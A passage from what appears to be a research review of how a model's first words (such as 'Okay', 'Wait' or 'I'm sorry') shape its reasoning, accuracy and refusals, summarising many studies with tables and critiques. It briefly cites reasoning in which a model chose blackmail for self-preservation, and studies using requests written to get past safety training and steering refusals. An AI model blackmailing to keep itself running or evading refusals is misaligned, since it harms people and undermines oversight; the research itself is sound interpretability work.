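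"Hmm" opens only 13 of nearly 149,000 reasoning traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". A word can work without opening many traces if the model has learned elsewhere that it introduces thinking aloud. The model trained only on earlier text already tended to continue "Hmm" with "I'm not sure what".

Accuracy with no supplied opening also rose after both edits, and Wang and colleagues can't say why. The edited models started with "To" more often, which may have helped. Some of the rise after "Chicken" could have the same cause, but that can't be the main reason for it. Accuracy after "Chicken" went from far below the level with no supplied opening to far above it, while accuracy after "Okay" went the other way when that word's own associations were changed.

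The experiments also worked on SmolLM3-3B, an open model from another developer, although reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of its training text in this stage. Renaming raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of traces to 10%, renaming raised accuracy from 1.4% to 25.8%.

SmolLM3 also shows how specific these associations are, since the same word triggered two routines depending on what came just before it. After the redirected text, with traces at 10%, "Okay" gave 2.4% following a blank line and 25.0% following the tag that marks the start of written reasoning, where the model had rarely seen "Okay" introduce a question.

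Instructions can acquire their effect in a similar way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo's sample. Afterwards, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 16.5% accuracy, up from 6.4%, and "Think step by step" gave 14.9%. "Duck duck goose" doesn't describe a way to solve problems, so the model must have learned what to do after it from the surrounding text.

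### The word has to come early

Whether "Okay" starts careful reasoning seems to depend on where it appears in the response. Wang and colleagues inserted it at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's responses to MATH-500. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when they inserted it at paragraph 1 or 2 and 23% to 30% at paragraphs 3 to 6, compared with 38% without any insertion.

One explanation is that the earlier text has already steered the model toward a particular approach. Another is that a short solution may be nearly finished by the third paragraph, so restarting the reasoning does more harm than good. The accuracies alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

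The model's internal states give some support to the first. Wang and colleagues compared the states during each response with states recorded while the model read different kinds of training text. Wherever they inserted "Okay", the states at first resembled those for reasoning traces. The resemblance lasted through the next 128 tokens when the word was inserted at paragraph 1 or 2, but soon faded at later paragraphs. The text before the word therefore seems to have determined whether its effect lasted.

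### On harder problems, later choices matter more

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the opening played a smaller role. They used 120 problems from four years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%, and the trained model consistently began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem".

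The main experiment combines the two models to generate a response one token at a time. At each step, the program gives both models the same text and compares their most likely next tokens. It uses the trained model's token if they differ and samples a token from the base model if they match. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions, including the start of every response, where the trained model's most likely token was always "Alright".

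Zhang and colleagues measured each intervention by the share of the training gain that it recovered:

(accuracy with the intervention − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00)

| What the base model receives | Correct | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then its own top token at each disagreement | 14.74% | 51% |
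| "Alright", then the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.44% | 91% |

The first word recovers 35% of the gain, and the later tokens add another 56%, or 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). The later tokens might help less after a different opening, so the two shares shouldn't be read as independent effects. Still, supplying only the first word can miss most of the improvement.

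The 35% is a rough figure. The base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs, a large spread compared with a gain of 3.2 points, and adding a comma and "I" halved the gain. "Alright" also often replaced "Assistant", the base model's most likely first token in about 43% of cases. In those cases, the base model was continuing the chat format instead of starting an answer. Any sensible first word might have helped with that, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try others.

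The responses were long, so replacing four per cent of the tokens meant about 250 replacements in each. In the 38 successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, but a few were clearly important. One problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the combined model had found 51 in one family of solutions and 67 in another, totalling 118. The base model would have started a new section next, but the trained model replaced that with "Wait", and the base model's continuation then identified one pair that belonged to both families. The correct answer is 117, which the base model alone never reached in 16 attempts.

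Timing matters even more for words like "Wait" than for the opening, and adding "Wait" by rule worked badly. Responses in the trained model's style contain the word about 5.7 times each, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted it at places where the models often disagreed, accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another rule added "Wait" whenever the base model ranked it among its top five choices, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

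Making the base model favor its likely responses more strongly didn't reproduce the gain either. Zhang and colleagues raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, rescaled the probabilities, and sampled from the resulting distribution. In theory, a rater's preference for familiar text would sharpen a model in the same way. With this sampling method, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, but there was no consistent gain on the AIME. The improvement from training on correct answers must therefore involve more than making likely responses even more likely.

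### Fewer openings, almost as many answers

The training also made the openings much less varied. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings, and the trained model 3.2. Zhang and colleagues counted the first 300 characters, around 50 words, as the opening, so the repetition extends well beyond the word "Alright".

The final answers narrowed much less than the openings. The base model gave 9.42 distinct answers in 16 attempts and the trained model gave 7.98, a drop of 15%, while the openings became about 80% less varied. Most of these answers are wrong, so their variety isn't good in itself, but it does mean that a nearly fixed opening can still lead to many different answers. "Alright, I have this problem" may commit the model to a way of working but not to a particular solution.

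The combined model kept more of the base model's variety, with 9.7 distinct openings, although every response began with the same word. The variety seems to have helped over many attempts. Given 256 tries at each problem, the combined model solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its advantage over the trained model is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model is just short of significance.

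Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing one model at random for each whole response, with odds that gave about the same accuracy on a single attempt. That mixture solved 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts, so it mattered that both models contributed to the same response. Running both at every step takes a lot of computation, and the comparison counts attempts, not computing time. Still, the result suggests that much of the accuracy gained in training is possible without losing as much variety.

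### Why the two studies give different answers

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. The table gives the share of the training gain that a supplied opening recovered, calculated the same way for both studies.

| Study | Model | Problems | Base | With opening | After training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
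| Wang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022 to 2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

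On Olmo, the opening recovers the whole gain on the easier problems and roughly half of it on the AIME, which is not so far from Zhang and colleagues' result. A harder problem takes more steps and gives a model more chances to go wrong after a good start. Qwen3-14B doesn't fit this pattern, though, since its opening recovers about the whole gain on the AIME too. (Each year of the AIME has only 30 problems, so the individual percentages are imprecise.)

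The share also depends on how much the training achieved, because an opening can more easily match a small improvement than a big one. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B from the same base model, but Zhang and colleagues' version scored 84% on MATH-500 and 23% on each of the two AIME years in the table, compared with 75%, 15% and 11% for Wang and colleagues' version. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the studies used different prompts and length limits. But the training also differed. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps on the MATH problems alone, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps on a different and larger set.

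Wang and colleagues searched for an opening that worked well, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the one their trained model favoured. For Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues' search had picked "To determine", and training in their study raised the probability of starting with "To" from 0.20 to 0.58. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training the same base model led it to favour "Alright". The prompts also differed, but a base model evidently has several openings that reinforcement learning could make habitual.

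Finally, the studies measured the later tokens differently. Wang and colleagues found that the average divergence after the opening was small. Zhang and colleagues counted every place where the models' top choices differed, which was still 3% to 4% of tokens in the second half of a response. These findings are compatible because a small average can include a small share of positions where the models disagree sharply, which adds up to many positions over thousands of tokens. Whether those choices change the final answer probably depends on how hard the problem is.

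### One sentence from a trained model

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also reports a result for openings longer than a word or two. The paper studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. It found that keeping only the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix, scaled up to the size of the full change, preserves most of the reasoning gain.

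Cai and colleagues had a model modified in this way write the first 20 tokens of each response, about one sentence, and had the base model write the rest. The base model then performed almost as well as the fully trained model. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from the early part of the reasoning, where the model sets out the problem and chooses an approach.

A twenty-token opening can include details of the problem as well as a stock phrase. In one of their examples, the modified model starts with "Alright", says it has a geometry problem and begins to restate what it has to find. As with nudging, the model that wrote the opening had read the problem, so the opening might help by directing attention to the right quantity. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that generic words add little beyond the first two tokens. When they lengthened Olmo's opening to "Okay, so I need to find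 the", accuracy stayed about the same, and it fell when the added words no longer suited every problem.

### Where the effect disappears

All the training in these comparisons rewarded correct final answers rather than thoughtful-sounding openings like "Okay". In RLHF, raters can prefer an opening for its tone, regardless of its effect on the rest of the response. These results therefore don't show that an apology or a compliment learned from raters would change how a model works in the same way.

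Wang and colleagues' main results also concern base models and models trained directly from them. Fully post-trained models gained less. On MATH-500, a supplied opening changed the accuracy of Olmo's explicit-reasoning version from 96.5% to 96.4%, and of its conversational version from 92.1% to 93.7%. The post-trained Qwen3 models gained 6 to 7 points with their reasoning mode off, though their responses roughly doubled in length. They gained nothing with it on, since a model that already reasons at length doesn't need an opening to start it reasoning.

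Some base models gain little or nothing from these openings either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, already writes out solutions and gained only 2 to 3 points from its best openings. "Okay" lowered its score. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked on Llama-3.1-8B. The model usually gave no recognisable answer, and its highest score with any opening they tried was 2.0%. With four worked examples in the prompt it scored 18.7%, but each opening they then tried adding lowered that score.

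Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's training text may have contained less of the kind of reasoning that Olmo learned from. If so, Llama had no reasoning routine for "Okay" to trigger, and a different first word would not have helped.

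## How an opening keeps its influence hundreds of tokens later

When a supplied "Okay" leads a model to check its work, the checking may come a thousand tokens later. The opening could have this effect in two ways. It could shape the next few sentences, which then shape the sentences after them. Or the model could use the opening directly, since each layer of a transformer uses attention, a weighted average, to draw information from earlier tokens, and the first token stays available throughout the response.

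Text alone can carry an influence. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint from the question, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Since the hint was gone, its influence must have come through the reasoning they kept.

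### One changed word, 199 unchanged tokens

Liu and colleagues did the reverse by keeping the text and changing the word that had led to it. They used three small models, which they call Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of these models' reasoning starts with one of four words. "Okay" and "Alright" tend to begin long reasoning, while "To" and "First" tend to begin short reasoning. Forcing the model to start with each word produces the same difference in length. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) had earlier reported a consistent finding, that changing the first tokens can change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning.

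The main experiment has three steps:

1. Make the model start with one of the four words and write its reasoning in full.
2. Keep the first 200 tokens, but swap the first one for a word with the opposite tendency. The other 199 stay exactly as they were.
3. Have the model continue, and compare the length of the remaining reasoning with its length after the unedited 200 tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, swapping in "First" cut Qwen-7B's remaining reasoning from 1,019 tokens to 347, while accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. The swap would have had no effect if an opening worked only through the text that follows it. The table gives Qwen-7B's results on four kinds of problem.

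| Problems | New first word | Remaining tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | "First" | 1,019 → 347 | 94.8% → 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | "First" | 2,796 → 1,859 | 88.6% → 87.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | "First" | 2,587 → 2,250 | 85.1% → 85.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | "First" | 677 → 485 | 50.4% → 48.6% |
| GSM8K | "Okay" | 43 → 75 | 82.8% → 83.0% |
| MATH-500 | "Okay" | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
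| HumanEval (programming) | "Okay" | 1,690 → 2,373 | 84.4% → 85.7% |
| FOLIO (logic) | "Okay" | 124 → 224 | 42.3% → 45.5% |

In one GSM8K problem, the model had to work out how many goldfish a pet shop sold. It originally began its reasoning with "Okay, so I need to figure out how many goldfish" and continued for 659 tokens after the 200th, recalculating the answer several times. With "First" in place of "Okay", it worked out the same answer, 110, in 224 tokens and stopped.

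"First, so I need to figure out" is odd English that the model would rarely write. That oddness could affect the model's output regardless of what the new word means. But it wouldn't explain why the swaps have opposite effects, with "First" shortening the reasoning and "Okay" lengthening it.

The effect fades slowly. When Liu and colleagues swapped in "First" and kept only the 49 tokens after it, Qwen-7B's remaining reasoning on GSM8K was 73% shorter. When they kept 199 tokens, it was still 66% shorter. The extra 150 tokens, though written in the longer style, did little to keep the model in that style.

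Length isn't the same thing as correctness, and the two are related differently in the two directions. Shortening the reasoning cost little accuracy, but lengthening it on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 8.6 points for Qwen-7B and by 13.4 for Llama-8B. A long trace often has the answer well before it ends, so cutting the repeated checks may lose nothing, whereas a short trace may contain an error that checking would catch. The comparison also favours short reasoning somewhat, because Liu and colleagues stopped every trace at 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. (The swaps to "Okay" start from lower accuracy partly because they use only problems on which the short reasoning reached 200 tokens, and these are probably harder.)

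### Where the model goes back to the first word

Keeping the text fixed rules out the first explanation as a complete account, but it doesn't prove that later tokens draw on the opening directly. Changing the first word also changes the model's internal states at the 199 kept tokens, and later tokens could pick up the opening's influence from those states.

To find where the opening matters, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions after "First" and after "Okay" at every position, with the rest of the text the same. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two predictions and M is their average, it is

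J = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the KL divergence. Unlike the KL divergence, J stays the same when P and Q trade places, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the next token is either "Wait" or "So", and the chance of "Wait" is 80% after one opening and 20% after the other. Then J is about 0.19. A move from 50% to 80% gives about 0.05.

The tenth of positions with the highest J accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference, depending on the model and the problems. Peaks were more common near the start but also occurred much later. This concentration may not be special to openings, since a model gives one token nearly all the probability at most positions, and any earlier change would presumably show up mainly at the others. Liu and colleagues don't report the same measurement for a word changed elsewhere. They did find that positions with a higher J give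 more attention to the first token, with a correlation of 0.32 to 0.40 that fell only slightly after controlling for position.

To test whether attention causes the effect or only correlates with it, they stopped every layer from attending to the first token wherever J passed a threshold, and changed nothing else. This closed 51% to 96% of the gap in length between responses opening with "First" and those opening with "Okay" on the two sets of mathematics problems. Applying the same block at every third position instead closed less of the gap, although it affected more positions (33%, compared with at most 23%).

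On a GSM8K problem about the age of a boy's sister, Qwen-7B's reasoning took 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay". With blocking at 37 positions in one trace and 20 in the other, the lengths became 178 and 168 tokens.

Those two traces also show a limit of the test. After the blocking, both contain the phrase "let me break this down step by step" in their first line, which neither original has. Blocking seems to have begun almost at once, so it probably changed the early text as well as the later use of the opening. The 51% to 96% result therefore shows that direct attention to the opening matters at some point, but it doesn't separate the effect of that attention at token 500 from the effect of sentences it had already shaped at token 5.

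In another test, Liu and colleagues left attention unchanged but sampled the next token at the sensitive positions from the prediction the model would have made with the other opening. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and reasoning that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter. For Llama-8B on the MATH problems, changing the prediction at only 0.8% of positions was enough to lengthen the reasoning this much, so a few token choices evidently decide whether the model keeps reasoning or finishes.

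Several things remain unexplained. Part of the length gap remains after blocking and may come from the internal states of the tokens in between. Nobody has worked out which sensitive positions change the length and which change only the wording. On programming problems, where the opening already had a weaker effect, blocking every third position worked better than targeted blocking for two of the three models. All three models learned to reason from the same source, so other model families may behave differently.

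In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also found that direct attention explains only part of a sentence's influence. In 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter relative of these models, they estimated each sentence's total influence on later sentences by resampling, and its direct influence by blocking attention to it. The two measures correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Both measures are noisy, which would lower the correlation, but we would also expect a low correlation if much of a sentence's influence passes through the sentences in between.

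*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies a related effect, in which a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, shifts its answer to the next, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open models, this effect depended on a single direction in the model's internal states. Removing that direction eliminated the effect, with little damage to ordinary text prediction in 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models. It is still unknown whether an opening word like "Okay" influences later text through a similarly simple signal.

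### Recovering from a bad start

An opening can influence later text without making it hard for the model to change course. Most tests of how hard it is to change course use longer and more specific text than a stock opening.

In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models had to continue from the first 15% of one of their own wrong attempts at an AIME problem. Their accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they started afresh. Each model was tested on only ten problems, but it sometimes solved each of them, so lack of ability can't fully explain the drop. Letting parallel attempts share short summaries reduced the loss for one 14-billion-parameter model from 19.9 points to 7.8. Seeing an alternative made it easier for the models to abandon a wrong approach.

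*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 89% of 484 wrong answers from four models as early mistakes that the model never escaped. This figure doesn't measure how often models make an early mistake and recover, because those attempts end in correct answers and aren't in the sample.

The failure to recover is often not a failure to recognise the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own response. Given "The answer is 3" as the user's answer to 1 + 1, a model would correct it. Given the same words as its own answer, it simply stopped. Tsui defines the blind spot as

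1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

and found an average of 64.5% across 14 models without explicit reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so one word was usually enough to start a correction that the model wouldn't have started unaided. The habit probably comes from post-training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example had no words like "Wait" or "However", while in two of the three datasets of reasoning traces it had 30 or 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

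The inserted errors make the problem look easier to solve than it usually is. When Tsui attributed models' naturally occurring mistakes to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Reasoning models can follow an unhelpful start even though they often write "Wait". In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted the beginning of a solution to an unrelated question into the models' reasoning. The models often carried on with the unrelated question, and when the inserted text was short, larger models did so more than smaller ones. A reminder to think again helped only a little in these cases, but it helped much more when the inserted text was a complete wrong solution.

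### Getting into a wrong answer and getting out

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) makes the most direct claim that early tokens lead into an attractor. All the experiments use one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar gave it 61 prompts, such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", and sampled 20 completions of each. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. Since the prompt was identical each time, chance in the sampling must have determined whether a completion was correct or false.

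Akarlar then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal state from one run into another. Each patch copied the state of one layer at one token, and the model continued from there. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts.

| Direction | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run, patched from a false one | 87.5% became false | 68.5% |
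| False run, patched from a correct one | 33.3% became correct | 16.0% |

In a separate test at layer 20, patching four tokens in a row instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a false answer is a stable basin that a model enters easily and leaves only under sustained intervention.

The figures don't support so firm a conclusion, mainly because the first row has no baseline. When Akarlar resampled prompts without any patch, only 10.4% of the completions were correct. If most unpatched completions already fail, a high failure rate after a patch may be weak evidence of the patch's effect. Across all 27 prompts, the listed counts give 55% false completions in ordinary sampling. Akarlar needed to restart correct runs from the same token without a false patch and count how many still went wrong.

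The correction rate is also unstable. For a patch at layer 20 on the same token, it is 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in different parts of the paper. A table of controls labelled layer 20 gives 33.3%, which is the rate reported elsewhere for layer 24. With 24 trials, chance could produce differences of this size. The peak rates are probably too high, because they come from picking the best of 28 layers without a statistical correction. The average correction rate of 16.0% is close to the 12.5% that a patch from an unrelated prompt achieved.

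The asymmetry may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a basin. The first word after the Myanmar prompt is the answer, so once the model has written "Yangon" instead of "Naypyidaw", it can only become correct by retracting that word, which few texts do. It is also usually easier to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a false one, since there are many ways to be wrong. The model's state before the first word also predicted how often each prompt would produce false completions (correlation 0.78), mainly because some types of prompt were riskier than others, so much of the risk was already present before the response began.

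### Narrowing as the response grows

Models might also become harder to redirect because they come to have fewer plausible ways to continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, usually falls over the course of a response. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so progress toward an answer can't explain the decline.

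They tested whether a model's own text causes the decline. In one condition the model wrote normally. In the other, they replaced its first 30 or 60 tokens with randomly chosen tokens and let it continue from there, comparing the two at the same positions. The branching factor jumped where the random text ended and the model took over, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. This happened in base models and in post-trained ones. Post-training made the branching factor fall again faster, but it didn't create the decline. (The curve for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less clear, because its branching factor was only about 1.1 to 1.4 throughout.)

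Ordinary surprises can also widen the range of likely continuations. In one scenario, a robot must carry a fragile package along a corridor. The model read either that the robot had reached the corridor safely or that a cart was blocking the way and the grip had become unstable. Across scenarios like this, the bad news raised the branching factor of the next step, as did a message of random characters. The effect was smaller in more heavily post-trained models and sometimes close to zero.

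These experiments explain why a response tends to settle, but not why it settles into one routine rather than another. The model's choices narrowed again after random tokens replaced the whole start of the response, including the opening, so narrowing doesn't require any particular opening. A higher branching factor also doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed its plan, since it may be considering more ways to phrase the next step of the same approach.

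Another experiment, by Yang, Li and Holtzman, isn't good evidence of commitment, although they present it that way. They cut a reasoning model's responses at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new continuations, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. But the original continuations were also samples from the same model after the same text, so with unchanged settings the new ones should be just as accurate on average, however committed the model is. The drop must have some other cause, perhaps a difference in the sampling settings.

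### How well "attractor" fits

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines its basins strictly. Once the model's internal states enter one, they stay there, and the output no longer depends on the input. Stock openings don't meet the second condition, because after opening with "Okay", the models above still solved the goldfish problem they were given.

Long, careful reasoning also doesn't resist departure as a strong attractor would. With 199 tokens of it already in place, changing only the first word made the remaining reasoning on GSM8K about two thirds shorter. "Okay" seems to keep influencing later tokens directly, more than it starts a pattern of reasoning that then sustains itself. In Olmo-3-7B, however, "Okay" no longer helped when it came in the third paragraph or later. That test used a base model and added the word partway through instead of changing the first one, so position, training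 or both could explain the difference.

An opening's influence is more likely to persist through the plan or answer it contains. When Macar and colleagues removed sentences about self-preservation from reasoning that led to blackmail, the content stopped coming back after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing it hardly changed the decision. Sentences that set out a plan came back more persistently and had larger effects. The tests of bad starts also support this, since the models had trouble abandoning a particular mistake or question.

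A claim that a model has been captured by a basin or has escaped one needs a comparison with chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed gpt-4o-mini its own output and found that two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different states about 35% of the time. Inserted text often changed a run's state only temporarily. When the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion left 36% of runs outside their original state at the end. When the loop kept its whole history, longer insertions of about 1,500 tokens did so in 75% to 80% of runs. These results come from 30-step loops rather than single responses, but they suggest that text has a more lasting effect while it remains in the model's context. An opening normally stays in context until the response ends, which may be enough to explain its lasting influence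 without a basin.

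## Refusals: whether the first words make the decision or carry it

An opening apology may cause a refusal, or it may only express a decision the model reached while reading the request. Researchers can investigate which by examining the model's internal states before it writes anything.

### Predicting a refusal before the first word

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models that write out their reasoning: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, written to get past safety training, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound risky. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four separate classifiers judged it to be one.

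They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of its written reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal. That answer could come thousands of tokens later. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

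The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models when Ri and colleagues tested harmful and harmless requests separately. It scored 0.90 to 0.97 on the two kinds mixed together, but it could do well there just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The separate scores are more impressive because the probe had to predict which harmful requests the model would refuse.

The first word predicted very little. A classifier that saw only that word scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the mixed requests. For Olmo-3-7B-Think it scored exactly 0.50 with no variation, as it would if the model always began its reasoning with the same word. A word that hardly varies can't explain why a model refuses one request and answers another, so these models' reasoning preambles don't decide whether they refuse.

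Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the request. Their predictions were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near the end. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because a model's state halfway through a request can't reflect the half it hasn't processed yet.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had already made similar predictions for Llama 3.1 8B from the last token of the prompt. They instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and let the probe abstain when its confidence was low. The probe gave a confident prediction for more than 83% of requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. It was confident on only 44% and 15% of the questions in two sets that included unanswerable ones, where the model could reason aloud before declining. The outcome seems to become clear earlier when a request is harmful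 than when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

A probe may succeed just by detecting what the request is about, so it should be compared with a classifier given only the request's wording. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made this comparison on factual questions that small models either declined to answer or got wrong. The probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. In two of the three models, the internal state contained information about the coming refusal that simple features of the wording did not.

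### What the reasoning changes

A model could start out leaning towards refusal and then change course as it reasons. To see how often this happens, Ri and colleagues sampled eight pieces of reasoning for each request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers from each cut and calculated the continuation variance:

V = average of 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. V is 0 if the answers from each cut all agree and 1 if they always split evenly. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give 0.875 on average, because small samples are often uneven by chance.

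All four models scored below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and lower still at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. A score of 0.2 could mean that every cut led to the same outcome about 94% of the time. It could also mean that the outcome was a coin toss at 23% of the cuts and completely settled at the rest, so there could be a fair number of undecided cases despite the low average.

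A bigger difficulty arises if, as the description suggests, the model wrote its final answer straight after the cut. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates a model's "commitment", the chance that it would be correct if stopped now, from its "verdict", the chance that it will be correct if it keeps reasoning. The same distinction applies to refusals. A model that always complies when stopped at 20% and always refuses after reasoning in full would have zero continuation variance at both points, even though the reasoning reversed the outcome.

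Ri and colleagues compared refusal rates by sampling 32 responses to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Reasoning can evidently change a substantial minority of outcomes, but it didn't make any model consistently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

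A model's reasoning often wavers between refusing and complying after the outcome is nearly certain. For 500 requests, Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning swung between refusal and compliance at least once. In about 74% of these swings, the outcome was already fixed, meaning that at least 95 of 100 answers sampled just before the swing agreed on whether to refuse.

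Most swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. With 100 answers before and 100 after, the test would often miss a change from 50% to 60%, so some of them may have had small effects. The swings that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation therefore seems to occur in these models, but not very often.

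*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that on ordinary reasoning problems, a model's final answer often becomes fixed in a single step, and that in some settings up to 87% of the reasoning tokens come after that step.

### When the same request leads to both outcomes

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on requests that each model would refuse if it always chose its most likely next token. They sampled ten responses to each request, with more randomness than usual. Most responses were still refusals, but for a minority of requests, at least one response was coherent and not a refusal.

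The request and the model's internal state before the first word were the same all ten times, so the difference must have come from the tokens the model sampled. This result alone doesn't show whether the opening or a later word was responsible.

Experiments that supply the opening give more direct evidence. In the XSTest experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that "I'm sorry" made the base model Olmo-3-7B refuse both safe and unsafe requests, while the reasoning opening (a paragraph break followed by "Okay") made it more selective about what it refused.

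After the reasoning opening, the base model discussed the request before answering it. It planned an explanation for someone who wanted to stop a Python process, and called an unsafe request "a serious and illegal question". This made its refusals more like those of Olmo's post-trained versions, without any change to its weights.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model's internal states shifted towards those for refusal text after the apology, and towards those for reasoning traces after "Okay". One plausible explanation is that "I'm sorry" leads the model to continue a kind of text in which a refusal always follows, whereas in reasoning traces the writer usually considers the question first. That can't be the whole explanation, because another opening also shifted the states towards reasoning traces but didn't make the model more selective.

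A base model has had no safety training, so it may depend on its opening more than an assistant would. Kazei ran a related test on Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained model. When this model declines a factual question, it nearly always begins with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei shifted the model's internal state towards or away from refusal at the last token of the prompt, and did not intervene on any later token. The table gives results for 30 questions of each kind.

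| Questions | Shift | Opens with refusal wording | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally answered wrongly | None | 10% | 0% |
| Originally answered wrongly | Towards refusal | 97% | 30% |
| Originally refused | None | 100% | 100% |
| Originally refused | Slightly away from refusal | 23% | 40% |

Kazei then supplied the refusal wording directly, without changing the internal state, and again about a third of the responses ended as refusals. The shift therefore seems to have worked through the first word alone. With only 30 questions, a rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 49%, so the two methods' true refusal rates could still differ considerably.

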